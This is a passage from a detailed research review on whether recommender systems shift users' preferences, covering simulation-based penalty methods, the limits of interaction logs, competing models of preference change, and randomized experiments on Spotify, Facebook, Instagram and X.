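On a real platform, designers would have to score policies with the learned model (estimated evaluation) and would probably have to train them in it too. Carroll and colleagues tested both steps for the RL policies. Each cell below gives the oracle score, then the estimated score.

| Policy and training | Engagement | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
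|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalized RL, true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| RL, learned simulator | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalized RL, learned simulator | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

Most encouragingly, a penalized policy trained only in the learned simulator scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as well as one trained on them directly. So in this setting, designers could get most of the benefit of the penalty without trying out unfinished policies on users.

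Training without the penalty in the same simulator produced the worst policy. It got 15% less engagement than its counterpart trained on the true users, and the items its users picked suited their initial and natural preferences even less.

The estimated sums are slightly too low for the penalized policies, by 1.18 and 0.37, and too high for the unpenalized ones, by 2.58 and 3.81. This is bad for a safety test, because the largest errors favour the policies the test is supposed to catch. For both unpenalized policies, the true natural score is negative but the estimate is positive. The model predicts that users who had followed their natural path would have liked the recommended items, when they would have disliked them.

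For the RL policy trained on true users, the estimated distance from the natural path is 3.53, but the true distance is 8.58. Designers using this estimate to reject any policy with a distance above 4 would have approved this one.

The estimated scores, like the true ones, rank both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones. But they reverse the order of the two penalized policies, although Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the ordering. The policy trained on true users has a higher true score than the one trained in the simulator (16.05 to 15.52) but a lower estimated score (14.87 to 15.15). The reversal is small, and it probably occurs because the simulator-trained policy was optimized for the same model that then scored it.

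The paper also reports that the two kinds of evaluation correlate strongly. Across the four policies, the correlation between the sums is above 0.99. But with only four policies, two with very high sums and two with very low ones, almost any sensible measure would correlate strongly. A harder test would include the myopic policies, whose true sums of 9.69 and 12.90 lie in between. The estimate for the RL policy trained on true users, 8.91, is close to the unpenalized myopic policy's true sum. The finding that RL is 35% worse than myopic training comes from oracle evaluation, so it doesn't show that designers with only the learned model would have noticed the difference.

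### Where the errors come from

The errors do not seem to come from generally poor tracking of users' current preferences. Carroll and colleagues tested the network for future preferences on 2,500 histories it had not trained on, against exact inference with the true rule, the best possible method. The two performed similarly, and the network for initial preferences also came close to this limit.

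To test the counterfactual network, Carroll and colleagues calculated how the preferences of each user in the held-out histories would have developed with random slates, which is possible only in a simulation. They then inferred the user's initial preferences from the ordinary history and had the network predict how they would develop with the random slates. It generally did somewhat worse than the other two networks. They suggest this is likely because the estimate of initial preferences is only approximate and because the random recommender differs from the policies that produced the training data.

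For the unpenalized policy trained in the simulator, about 3.3 of the total error of 3.81 comes from the natural preferences and only 0.44 from the initial ones. This suggests that the first cause is the smaller one and that most of the error arises when the network works forward from the initial preferences. For the unpenalized policy trained on true users, the total understates the individual errors because they partly cancel out. The natural score is 3.14 too high and the initial score 1.36 too high, but engagement is 1.91 too low.

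The second cause needs some qualification, because the random recommender was not very new to the networks. In another test, Carroll and colleagues used the network for future preferences to simulate 1,000 users from scratch under random slates. The predicted drift looked much like the real drift, and they present this as success on a policy they had no data for. But half of the logs came from a policy that showed the even slate 80% of the time. That policy has about an 11% chance of showing ten even slates in a row, so around 400 of the 7,500 training histories should be exactly what a random recommender would produce.

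Sustained pressure in one direction, by contrast, was very rare in the logs. In the other half of the histories, the policy picked each slate at random from a set with 36 centres. The chance that five slates in a row fall within 30° of a particular direction is about 1 in 3,600. This may be why the model is least accurate for users whom a recommender has pushed hard. Real logs would probably have the opposite problem, with plenty of personalized feeds and very little of the random exposure a model needs to estimate the natural path.

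### A wrong choice model

In the main experiments, the method had the correct choice model, including the value of $\beta$ at every angle on the circle, so the networks did not have to learn that users at 270° are unusually predictable. A real platform would have to guess how consistently different people act on their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the prediction tests with wrong values of $\beta$ to see how much such errors matter. The estimates of users' next preferences were still close to those from exact inference, and the estimates of initial preferences were affected even less. The results got worse as the error in $\beta$ grew.

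The network also predicted choices in the held-out histories better when the assumed choice model was closer to the true one. A platform can observe choices but not preferences, so it could train the network with several candidate choice models and keep the one that leads to the best predictions.

The test covers only a mild kind of mistake, since the wrong model is still a conditional logit and differs from the true one only in $\beta$. It also covers only the prediction of preferences. Carroll and colleagues did not report scores for policies trained or judged with the wrong choice model, so it is unclear whether the penalty would still work or how much larger the errors in the estimated sums would be.

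Newer simulated users could provide a harder test. In an experiment from *SimUSER* (2025), 50 users simulated by language models browsed a recommender that offered only action and horror films. Their ratings of those genres tended to rise, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and their ratings of very different genres generally fell. These users' tastes shift with what they see, but nobody has specified their choice model, so a method tested on them would have to work without knowledge of the correct one.

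## What interaction logs cannot reveal about preferences

In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues knew the choice model, designed the policies that produced the logs, and let only the feed influence users. A real platform has none of these advantages. Its logs lack some of the information it would need, and collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't provide it.

### Taste or noise

Take the earlier slate with one political clip and one set of match highlights. With $\beta = 1$, a politics fan picks the political clip 73% of the time and a sports fan 27%. A user who has an 80% chance of being a politics fan therefore picks it 64% of the time. But so does someone who is certainly a politics fan and chooses less consistently, with $\beta$ at about 0.57:

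$$0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27 \approx \frac{e^{0.57}}{e^{0.57} + 1} \approx 0.64$$

Now suppose the share of political picks across the platform rises from 64% to 73% over a year. If $\beta$ was 1 all along, every sports fan has become a politics fan. If everyone was a politics fan to begin with, nobody's taste has changed, and people have only become more consistent. The estimated preference shift therefore depends on an assumption about $\beta$ that we cannot test with these picks.

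Other evidence can help distinguish a mix of fans from politics fans who choose inconsistently. If the platform replaces the highlights with a cooking video, which neither group cares about, the political clip should win 68% of the time with a mix of fans and still 64% with politics fans alone. The platform can also follow the same people over two picks from the original slate. With a mix of fans, 44% should pick politics both times, compared with 41% if they are all inconsistent politics fans. But this comparison assumes that tastes stay the same between picks, when the platform is trying to find out how they change.

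Even a log covering every possible slate can't separate the strength of a user's preferences from $\beta$. In the choice formula, $\beta$ only appears multiplied by $u$, so if the preferences become twice as strong while $\beta$ halves, all the choice probabilities stay the same. When a user becomes more predictable, the log can't show whether they feel more strongly or choose more carefully. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every preference vector the same length, which means that preferences in their experiments can change direction but not strength.

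The paper's main defense for assuming a known choice model is that learning it together with the preference dynamics would be even harder. A platform can compare candidate choice models by how well they predict held-out choices, but this can't distinguish the two explanations of the 64%, because they predict the same choices.

In the paper's experiments, restricting the form of the network's beliefs about preferences was enough to recover good estimates of them. This is mildly reassuring, but the simulated users chose by a conditional logit, which real users may not do.

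Designers could also do without a choice model by predicting clicks and penalizing changes in them. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but object that it abandons the idea that preferences underlie behaviour. If clicks on sport fell, for example, the designers could not tell whether tastes had changed or the sport clips had got worse.

The logit model also treats every departure from a user's favourite as random. Someone who clicks on gossip every night and regrets it the next morning isn't choosing at random, but a conditional logit fitted to their clicks counts the habit as a preference for gossip. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* models a platform that wants to serve its users but observes only their engagement. In this model, users get very little out of the platform if it treats engagement as a proxy for what they value.

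### What more data can't settle

*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that a related ambiguity remains however much data is collected. The paper divides a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that depends on hidden circumstances. A customer of a food delivery app might always like noodle soup to some degree, $z_1$, and like it more in cold weather, by an amount $z_2$. Suppose the model scores the soup as $z_1 + z_2$. Someone could replace $z_1$ with $w = z_1 + z_2$ and score the soup as $w$ alone. Every prediction would stay the same, but the supposedly stable part, $w$, would now change with the weather.

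A platform that wants to separate a user's own taste from its feed's influence faces much the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity in their setting by restricting the model. They assume that the hidden circumstances depend on the user's observed features through a standard family of probability distributions, and that those circumstances affect preferences only through a polynomial. If both assumptions are correct and users vary enough, the changeable part can be recovered, except for its labels and scale.

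On three datasets, their model beat thirteen others on all twelve measures of ranking quality under changed conditions, by up to 25.6%. This is good evidence that the model predicts well, but much weaker evidence that it has found the true division, because, as they prove, a wrong division can predict equally well.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* proves a more hopeful result. If a designer knows the exact rule by which tastes change and can observe how much a user likes each item, the user's reactions distinguish their initial preferences from any similar ones. The recommended items must also together cover every dimension of taste, because a feed of only politics would reveal little about a taste for sport. But Carroll and colleagues do not know the rule beforehand. They have to learn it from the same log, which records picks instead of ratings.

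### Histories that aren't in the data

A new policy can also show users sequences of slates that no earlier policy produced. Suppose a news app has never shown anyone the same topic twice, and its readers' liking for a topic starts at 0.50. One model adds 0.05 to this liking with each repeat, while another subtracts 0.05. Both fit the log equally well because it contains no repeats. If a new recommender shows a topic and then repeats it five times, the first model predicts a liking of 0.75 and the second predicts 0.25. A neural network trained on this log would still produce a forecast, but the forecast would depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

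Carroll and colleagues hope to find variety in real logs. The logs need varied sequences as well as varied items. The trained policies chose among only six slates, but over ten steps this allows about 60 million sequences, and the networks learned from 7,500 histories. The method therefore depends on similar histories having similar effects. The researchers also expect real people to be more complicated than their simulated users, because beliefs about the world affect what people come to like. They warn that capturing this might take far more data, and more diverse data.

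Real feeds often repeat topics, but mostly for people who already like them. If football fans see fifty football clips a week and everyone else sees two, heavy exposure will correlate with heavy clicking whether or not exposure creates any interest. Comparing users with their own past behavior only partly solves this, since a good recommender shows more football to people whose interest is already growing. The platform can separate exposure from existing interest by choosing some slates at random, though this reduces engagement somewhat.

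Logs are also less complete than the notation $s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}$ suggests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses six months of records from a mobile news app that asks users for their preferences when they join and lets them revise their answers later. A full history of those revisions could have been direct evidence of preference change, but the available table holds only each user's current profile. The recommendation logs also don't cover every item that users might have seen.

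*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) cautions that a missing click doesn't necessarily indicate dislike. The user may never have looked at the item. If so, the item wasn't really part of the slate the user chose from, and the choice model is comparing the chosen item with the wrong alternatives.

### Influences outside the feed

Suppose a platform launches a new recommender a month before an election, and political clips rise from 10% to 14% of all clicks. If they rise from 10% to 13% in a randomly chosen group that kept the old recommender, the new one accounts for only one of the four percentage points. Without such a group, a model trained on the logs can explain the rise only through slates and past choices, and it may attribute all of it to the recommender.

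*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user's opinion as a weighted average of their initial opinion, other people's opinions, and the recommended item if they click on it. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A user starts at 0, other people's opinions average 0.5, and the recommended article is at 1. Clicking moves the user to 0.45. If the user ignores the article, the model rescales the two remaining weights to add up to 1, and the user still moves to about 0.21.

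The friends may have got their opinions from the same platform. In that case the recommender influences even a user who never clicks, and giving this one user random slates would not remove its influence. The "natural" path that Carroll and colleagues use as a baseline could then include the recommender's effects on everyone else. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh support their model with proofs and simulations, so the size of this effect on a real platform is an open question.

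People also find content outside the platform. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, contrasts automated audits, in which blindly following recommendations leads to increasingly extreme content, with studies of real users' browsing, which suggest that people mostly reach such content by other means, such as other websites. A platform's log would look much the same whether a user changed their mind on another site or because of the recommender.

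### What repetition does to a taste

When the data can't settle how tastes change, the answer depends on the choice of model. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) argues that this choice should start from effects that psychologists have already documented, and turns three of them into equations.

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the equation, a user's preferences move a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each item they see, whether or not they like it:

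$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(x_t - u_t)$$

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency to return to a usual level of enjoyment after a change. Here, preferences drift back toward a fixed baseline $\bar{u}$ regardless of what the system recommends:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(\bar{u} - u_t)$$

Operant conditioning is learning from rewards and disappointments. Preferences move toward an item that was better than the user's recent average and away from one that was worse, and a bigger surprise has a bigger effect. (The printed formula for the surprise has its sign reversed, subtracting the new rating from the average, so anyone reusing it should follow the description instead.)

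A fourth possibility, biased assimilation, comes from research on polarization. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, describe people who see mixed evidence on a complex issue, find too much support in it for what they already think, and end up with more extreme opinions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* applies the idea to recommendations:

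$$u_{t+1} \propto u_t + \eta\,(u_t^\top x_t)\,x_t$$

The dot product is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not, so the user moves toward items they like and away from items they dislike. The symbol $\propto$ means the result is rescaled to length 1.

The models disagree even about the simplest case, in which a feed shows the same item ten times. With $\eta = 0.1$, and with the user's starting taste as the baseline for adaptation, a user's liking for the item becomes:

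| Model | User who starts at 0.20 | User who starts at −0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.47 | −0.47 |

Mere exposure and biased assimilation both make people who mildly like a feed's content like it more. Among people who mildly dislike the content, mere exposure leads them to like it, while biased assimilation makes them dislike it more. A designer who tested a new feed only on people who mildly liked its content might therefore conclude that the two effects differ only in speed.

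In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, conditioning makes a user's taste rise and fall in cycles. A recommender that always picks the predicted favourite first strengthens the user's taste for it. The user's expectations then rise too, a small disappointment weakens the taste, and further disappointments follow until the user has lost interest. The researchers know of no evidence in psychology for such oscillations and acknowledge that a flaw in their equation may be producing them.

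Satiation also predicts that repetition reduces liking. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* cites evidence that users quickly get bored of very similar recommendations, and notes that this creates negative feedback, whereas biased assimilation creates positive feedback for things people like. Satiation is hard to tell from a lasting loss of interest. A listener who is tired of a song may enjoy it again after a month's break, but a log can show this only if the recommender stopped playing the song and played it again later.

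*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a user's preferences are always slightly stronger than the system estimates. If the system predicts a 62% chance that a fairly impressionable user will like an item, the true chance might be 66%. When the system raises its estimate, the user's preference strengthens again. For items with a negative score, the user's preference is slightly more negative than the estimate, and both keep falling. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the only equilibrium is indifference to everything, that this equilibrium is unstable, and that the system's estimate of the user's preferences gets stronger at every step. It also reports a Facebook experiment in which showing less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%, but the experiment tested a remedy, not the assumed drift.

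Curmei and colleagues object that this model lets the system's estimate change the user's true preferences directly, which may get the causes wrong. They also consider it implausible that interest in one kind of content could grow without limit, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' model. They criticize Carroll and colleagues for borrowing a theory of chosen preferences from economics without discussing whether it applies to recommender systems.

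Laboratory experiments suggest that exposure can either increase or decrease how much people like something. In an advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to product images of a certain shape raised their attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In other studies, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, whereas a platform needs to know how preferences change over months.

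The disagreement also affects the baseline for judging a recommender. With random recommendations, users who follow the mere-exposure equation end up lukewarm about everything, while users who follow the adaptation model return to their old tastes. Under biased assimilation, users who all see the same random items eventually split into two opposed camps. "Natural preference shifts" could mean any of these outcomes, so a platform with the wrong model might penalize a recommender for steering users away from an outcome they would never have reached anyway.

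High engagement and varied consumption don't show that a recommender leaves users' preferences unchanged. Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that offers only items in the direction in which a user's tastes are already moving. When users were modeled on the mere-exposure effect, so that they came to like what they were shown, this recommender achieved both higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard one because it was designed to keep changing their tastes.

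The researchers did not test their equations on platform data, although they list this as the final step of their method. Some newer models add realistic detail but still don't use platform data. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) makes the change in a user's opinion depend on how long the user watches a video. The work is entirely in simulation, where viral content can reduce polarization.

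In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Nobody's taste changes in their model, but people return more often when they get good recommendations and gradually leave when they get bad ones. A service with a large enough majority of mainstream listeners can therefore lose all its niche listeners. The researchers report that departures on the real service fit this pattern.

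When users leave a platform, aggregate data can seem to show a preference shift even if no one's preferences have changed. Suppose that 60 pop fans play a recommended pop song 90% of the time and 40 jazz fans play it 20% of the time, for an average of 62%. If half the jazz fans leave, the average rises to 72.5%, and the audience seems to have grown fonder of pop. Tracking each user separately avoids this mistake for those who stay, but the log contains no data on what the users who left liked afterward.

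### Language models as simulated users

Most of the recent evidence on language models concerns whether they choose like people, not whether their tastes change like people's. It therefore does little to show that they can get around these problems, even though they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and don't need an equation for how tastes change.

*Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to imitate individual users. The model receives a user's profile, their interaction history and a list of options, then writes out its reasoning and picks one option. It predicts the user's next choice but not their later tastes.

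*SR-Agent* (2026) describes a test by Yoon and colleagues in which language models played users of a conversational recommender. The models picked items, stated preferences, asked for recommendations and gave feedback, but they differed systematically from people.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that a simulated user's activity level affects what it seems to like. Designers typically give each simulated user some tastes, which should determine what it engages with, and an activity level, which should determine only how long it browses. The unintended effect on preferences distorts the satisfaction scores that designers use to compare recommenders. According to the paper, few researchers have checked whether such simulators behave as specified. Anyone measuring preference shifts could therefore mistake the effect of an unrelated line in the simulated user's prompt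 for a change of taste.

Some simulators do let tastes change. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, each shopper has a written profile and a short-term memory of its most recent choices. The designers chose how long the memory would be and when the profile would update, and both choices probably affect how fast the shoppers change. The resulting shifts show that a language model can act out a change of taste when the simulation is designed to produce one. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* gives more direct evidence about realism. It compared real and synthetic users and found that the real users' interests drifted more than three times as fast.

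Predicting a user's next choice accurately is weak evidence that a model can predict long-run change, whether it is a language model or Carroll and colleagues' network. Suppose that a user's chance of clicking on angry videos starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.01 with each one. A simulator that estimates the current chance correctly but assumes it will never change is off by only 0.01 at the next step, which would barely affect its test score. In a test on logs, the simulator can keep updating its estimate from the user's real clicks. In a forecast it has no new clicks to use, so after 40 videos it still predicts 0.50 when the true chance is 0.90.

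A harder test would give the simulator users' early histories, have it simulate the following months without correction, and compare the simulated choices with the users' actual ones. Ideally, the platform would have switched some of those users at random to a different recommender, so that the test could also check the simulator's predictions of the switch's effect.

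## Evidence on preference shifts in real users

Randomized experiments avoid some of the problems with logs because they randomly assign what people see. Researchers have run many on recommendations and measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is consumption, meaning what people click, play or watch, and the second is stated taste, meaning how much people say they like something. The third is opinion or feeling, such as a view on the minimum wage or warmth toward a political party. A recommender can change consumption by changing the slate, even if the user's tastes and opinions stay the same.

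### Ratings that drift toward the prediction

Many recommenders display a predicted rating beside each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius and colleagues, tested in three laboratory experiments whether this prediction affects how much people say they like the item. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching. The researchers distorted some predictions and measured the drift, which is the participant's rating minus the system's undistorted prediction. If the system predicts three stars but displays four, and the participant gives 3.3, the drift is 0.3.

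The ratings moved toward the displayed number, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. It was linear, so a larger distortion moved ratings proportionally further.

This change in stated taste may not reflect a change in actual taste. Viewers may have enjoyed the programme more because they expected to, or they may have been unsure how to rate it and used the number on the screen. Ratings collected straight after viewing also can't show whether anyone would choose the programme again a month later. If a preference model is trained on ratings, part of what it learns as taste could be the influence of the system's earlier predictions.

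### What people play and watch

The largest experiment on consumption took place on Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses data from two weeks in 2019, when 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. For some, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music history. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

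Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it lowered the variety of categories each person listened to by about 11% and made listeners differ more from one another. Streams that began on the home screen rose by 56%, and streams that began elsewhere in the app, where the experiment had changed nothing, rose by 10%. Holtz and colleagues suggest, based on the increase elsewhere in the app, that personalized recommendations may affect preferences.

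A simpler explanation is that Spotify hid the shelf once a user had played or followed any podcast. People who kept listening to a show they had found there had to open it some other way, so their later streams would count as organic listening even if their tastes had never changed.

Consistent with this explanation, the differences between the groups shrank quickly over the following eleven weeks and in some cases disappeared. The number of podcasts on the home screen also varied a lot in those months, which makes the decline harder to interpret. The result is reassuring about a brief nudge, but a shelf that is removed after one success is a much milder treatment than years of daily recommendations.

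Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured both consumption and opinion. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the last video in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

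With the slanted version, the share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations, and the share that conservatives chose was 12 points lower. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in recommendations is enough to explain the change in viewing.

The recommendations barely changed people's opinions. The exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so larger ones would probably have shown up. The videos themselves could persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. A fourth experiment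 showed people fixed video sequences, some of them increasingly extreme, and also found no substantial shifts.

Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues note that this is long for a persuasion experiment, since the median in a set of comparable studies was 101 seconds. But participants used the site in only one sitting, and the researchers don't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

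### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Longer experiments need a platform's cooperation or a method that works without it. For the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with a reverse-chronological feed. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different material. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69% and uncivil posts fell by 43%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Yet the change had no significant effect on political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or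 affective polarization (hostility toward the other party).

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory more directly by cutting the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36% for a random half of 23,377 users. On seven of eight measures of political attitudes, the estimated effect was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They could confidently rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight.

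These precise results count against the idea that feeds quickly reshape political attitudes. People in the treatment group were also more likely to comment on or share a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to engage with a post from the other side, which is the opposite of what the mere-exposure equation implies. But engagement rates are poor evidence about taste here, because the intervention also changed which posts of each kind people saw.

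The design has limits that more participants wouldn't fix. Almost everyone had already used Facebook, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that had built up over years, though they found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have a larger effect than reducing it.

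How large an effect would have to be to matter is also debatable. *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, an evaluation from the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, compares the upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations, for about six weeks of changed ranking, with a nationwide increase of 1.1 in affective polarization. An effect of 0.03 would reach 1.1 in under five years if it recurred every six weeks and kept adding up, but it would stay small if it levelled off after the first six weeks. The evaluation concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization, but adds that there are other reasons to doubt that it has.

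### Switching an algorithm on

The Meta experiments took an algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching one on. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment switched some of them to the algorithmic one.

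The effects below are in standard deviations. For the political views, positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rejecting the criminal investigations into Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
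| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and people who were new to it started following some of them. Those accounts remained in their feeds. Even if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo follows, so an experiment that only turns it off can find no effect even when the algorithm has had one.

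This weakens the reassurance from the 2020 studies without overturning it. The group for whom the algorithm was new had only about 1,200 people, including its controls, so the estimates are rough. The combined effect on political attitudes was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more interested in news than other users. Reweighting the sample to adjust for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured traits might explain some of it.

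It is also unclear whether these people's preferences changed or only their beliefs. Their partisanship stayed the same, which would fit a change in beliefs alone, but party loyalty may just be slow to change.

### Re-ranking by content

Other researchers have changed X's feed without the company's help, using browser extensions that rearrange posts before the user sees them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. In a ten-day study with 1,256 participants, the researchers left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

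By the end of the study, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. In surveys placed inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by 5 points and seeing more raised it by as much, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. The emotional effects therefore seem to have faded quickly. Piccardi and colleagues did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

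*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports the longest test of this kind. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new rankings, which an extension applied to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking moved posts with compassion or reasoning up and posts with insults or outrage down. Another inserted news from reliable outlets with a range of political views.

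Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the direction agrees with the earlier study on X.

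If such effects built up steadily, six months should have produced a much larger change than one week did. The comparison is loose because the two studies altered different posts by different amounts, but it suggests that the effect on feelings levels off. Stray and colleagues think their study was long enough to capture the full effect on each user, because people usually take about three months to adjust to an algorithm change.

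*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects cases from industry in which effects kept growing. When the music service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A YouTube experiment with more diverse recommendations increased the number of daily viewers, and the increase was still growing after four months. These are effects on usage, and opinions may behave differently, but they make it risky to treat a null result after three months as final.

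A lasting change in users' behaviour may come from a change in the recommender rather than in their preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform caused a persistent rise in engagement. The paper attributes the rise largely to the recommender, which learned from users' responses to the campaign and then showed them better-matched content. Researchers who measured only engagement could easily have mistaken the better recommendations for a change in users' tastes.

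### Does changing users pay?

None of these experiments tests Russell's claim that a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement shifts people's preferences because the shift increases later engagement. Most changed feeds by a rule the researchers had written, so they provide some evidence about how people respond to content, but not about why a platform's training would select that content.

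The study of X's algorithm comes closest to showing that a recommender raises engagement by shifting preferences, since switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions. But posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, and a system optimising only for the next click would also have favoured them. The shift in opinion could therefore have been a side effect that didn't benefit the platform.

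In 2021, a commenter on zdgroff's *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* made this point and proposed settling it by asking whether training would still select a system that shows extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks immediately. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the same comparison to define the exploitation of user tampering. So far, researchers have approximated an answer only in simulations.

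The live tests of long-horizon recommenders at video platforms do vary the training objective, but the published results cover watch time and retention, not changes in users' tastes or opinions. A platform could combine the two kinds of study by randomly assigning people to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender with the same catalogue, surveying them throughout, and then giving everyone the same feed for a few weeks. zdgroff suggests a similar final stage, which would place people who had used a recommender in the same environment as people who hadn't, to see whose choices are easier to predict.

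If the long-horizon group's preferences had changed more, and the group had also engaged more with the common feed, the shift would have increased engagement. That still wouldn't prove that training selected the policy for this reason. Proving it would require the commenter's comparison with users whose preferences can't change, and only a simulator can provide such users.

### Data for checking a model of preference change

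To test a model of preference dynamics on real users, researchers need to randomly assign people to feeds, record what each person saw and chose, and measure their preferences without relying on their clicks. The measurements have to start before the feeds change and continue after the feeds return to normal, so that researchers can tell a passing mood from a lasting change in taste.

The data from Stray and colleagues are close to what is needed to test a model like Carroll and colleagues' on real users. Their extension recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. Participants also received three rounds of surveys and a weekly question inside their feeds. Someone could train such a model on the control group and the groups given four of the new rankings, then test whether it predicts the choices and survey answers of the group given the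 fifth.

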